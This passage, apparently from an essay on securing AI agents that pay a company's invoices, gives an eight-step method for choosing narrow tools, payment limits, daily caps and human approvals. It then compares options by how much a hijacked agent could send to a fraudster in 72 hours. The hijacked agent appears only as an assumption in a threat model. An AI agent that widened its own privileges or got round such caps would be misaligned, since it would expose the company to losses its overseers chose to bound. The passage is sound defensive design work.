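The reply seems strongest for payments, bookings, stock orders and similar transactions, where typed records existed long before AI agents did. It is weakest for work that produces advice or persuasion, because the value of that work depends on what people do after reading it. The critics are right that such work is a large part of what people now use AI for. That is a good argument against relying on narrow interfaces for everything, but a company can decide how to pay its suppliers without resolving that broader question.

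### Choosing an interface

A company can work through the choice as follows.

1. Collect the tasks. Take a month of real work, with the value of each task and a note of who would do it if the agent couldn't. For the invoice agent, this includes the awkward cases, such as credit notes and duplicate bills.

2. Decide on the largest loss the company could survive. If that is $50,000, reject any design that exposes more, however much work it saves.

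3. Start with the narrowest interface that could do the main job, here get_invoice and pay(invoice_id), and repeat the proof after adding any tool.

4. Run the tasks on a test copy of the company's systems. Record C(0), C(1), C(∞) and the approval load. Give every design the same number of approvals when comparing them, and include the company's present way of working.

5. Offer each design calls that the tasks don't need, and add up the weights of those it allows. Include the calls the company fears most, such as a payment to a new account, even if no agent has ever proposed one.

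6. Find out why each failed task failed, and try the remedies that add no privilege first. The agent may not know the rules it has to plan around, or it may need to combine typed tools in a program. If a function is missing, add a typed tool that takes its values from trusted records. Raise limits after that. Add a shell last, and only in a sandbox that can't reach the bank or write to the records.

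7. For each proposed widening, compare the approvals it saves with the loss it adds. Also ask what the environment model would now have to include. If a new email tool would bring every recipient into the model, the company may be giving up a guarantee for a small convenience.

8. Remove every tool that the tasks didn't use, and repeat the measurements when the model, the tools or the work changes.

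The seventh step is the hardest. Suppose, for example, that the company uses pay(account, amount), with a $2,000 limit per payment and a rolling daily cap of $10,000, and wants to free the clerk from approving the 30 larger invoices. Raising the payment limit to $6,000 wouldn't be enough, because payments in a normal month average about $11,400 per working day. The company would also have to raise the daily cap, say to $20,000.

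This saves 30 approvals a month but doubles the 72-hour exposure from $30,000 to $60,000, since the possible loss is the cap multiplied by the number of 24-hour windows. If the larger invoices arrive on random days, four or more will fall on the same day about once a month. At the average amounts, that day's bills will exceed even the new cap, and at least one payment will have to wait until the next day.

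If the clerk spends 42 minutes on each approval and an hour of the clerk's time costs $50, the change saves $1,050 a month. It puts an extra $30,000 at risk, so it breaks even when the chance of a fraud that uses the whole allowance is 3.5% a month. If the clerk spends only six minutes on each approval, the change saves $150 a month and breaks even at 0.5%. Both calculations make the change look better than it is, because they ignore the bad invoices that the clerk would have caught. The company also has no good way to estimate the chance of fraud, and a fraudster who learns of the higher limit has more reason to try.

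The three-way match offers a better trade, provided that the software takes the account and the amount from the company's records.

| Option | Approvals a month | Most a hijacked agent can send to a fraudster in 72 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Keep both limits | 30 | $30,000 |
| Raise them to $6,000 and $20,000 | 0 | $60,000 |
| Keep both limits, and let software pay matched larger invoices under a separate cap | 6 | $30,000, unless someone has falsified an order or a delivery record |

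Matched payments settle bills that the company owes, so an attacker who hijacks the agent gains nothing by making them. The company must still trust the employees who place orders and record deliveries, and it should count any extra record-keeping as a drawback. The option removes 24 of the 30 approvals. A person still reviews the six invoices that failed the match, which are the ones that most need it.
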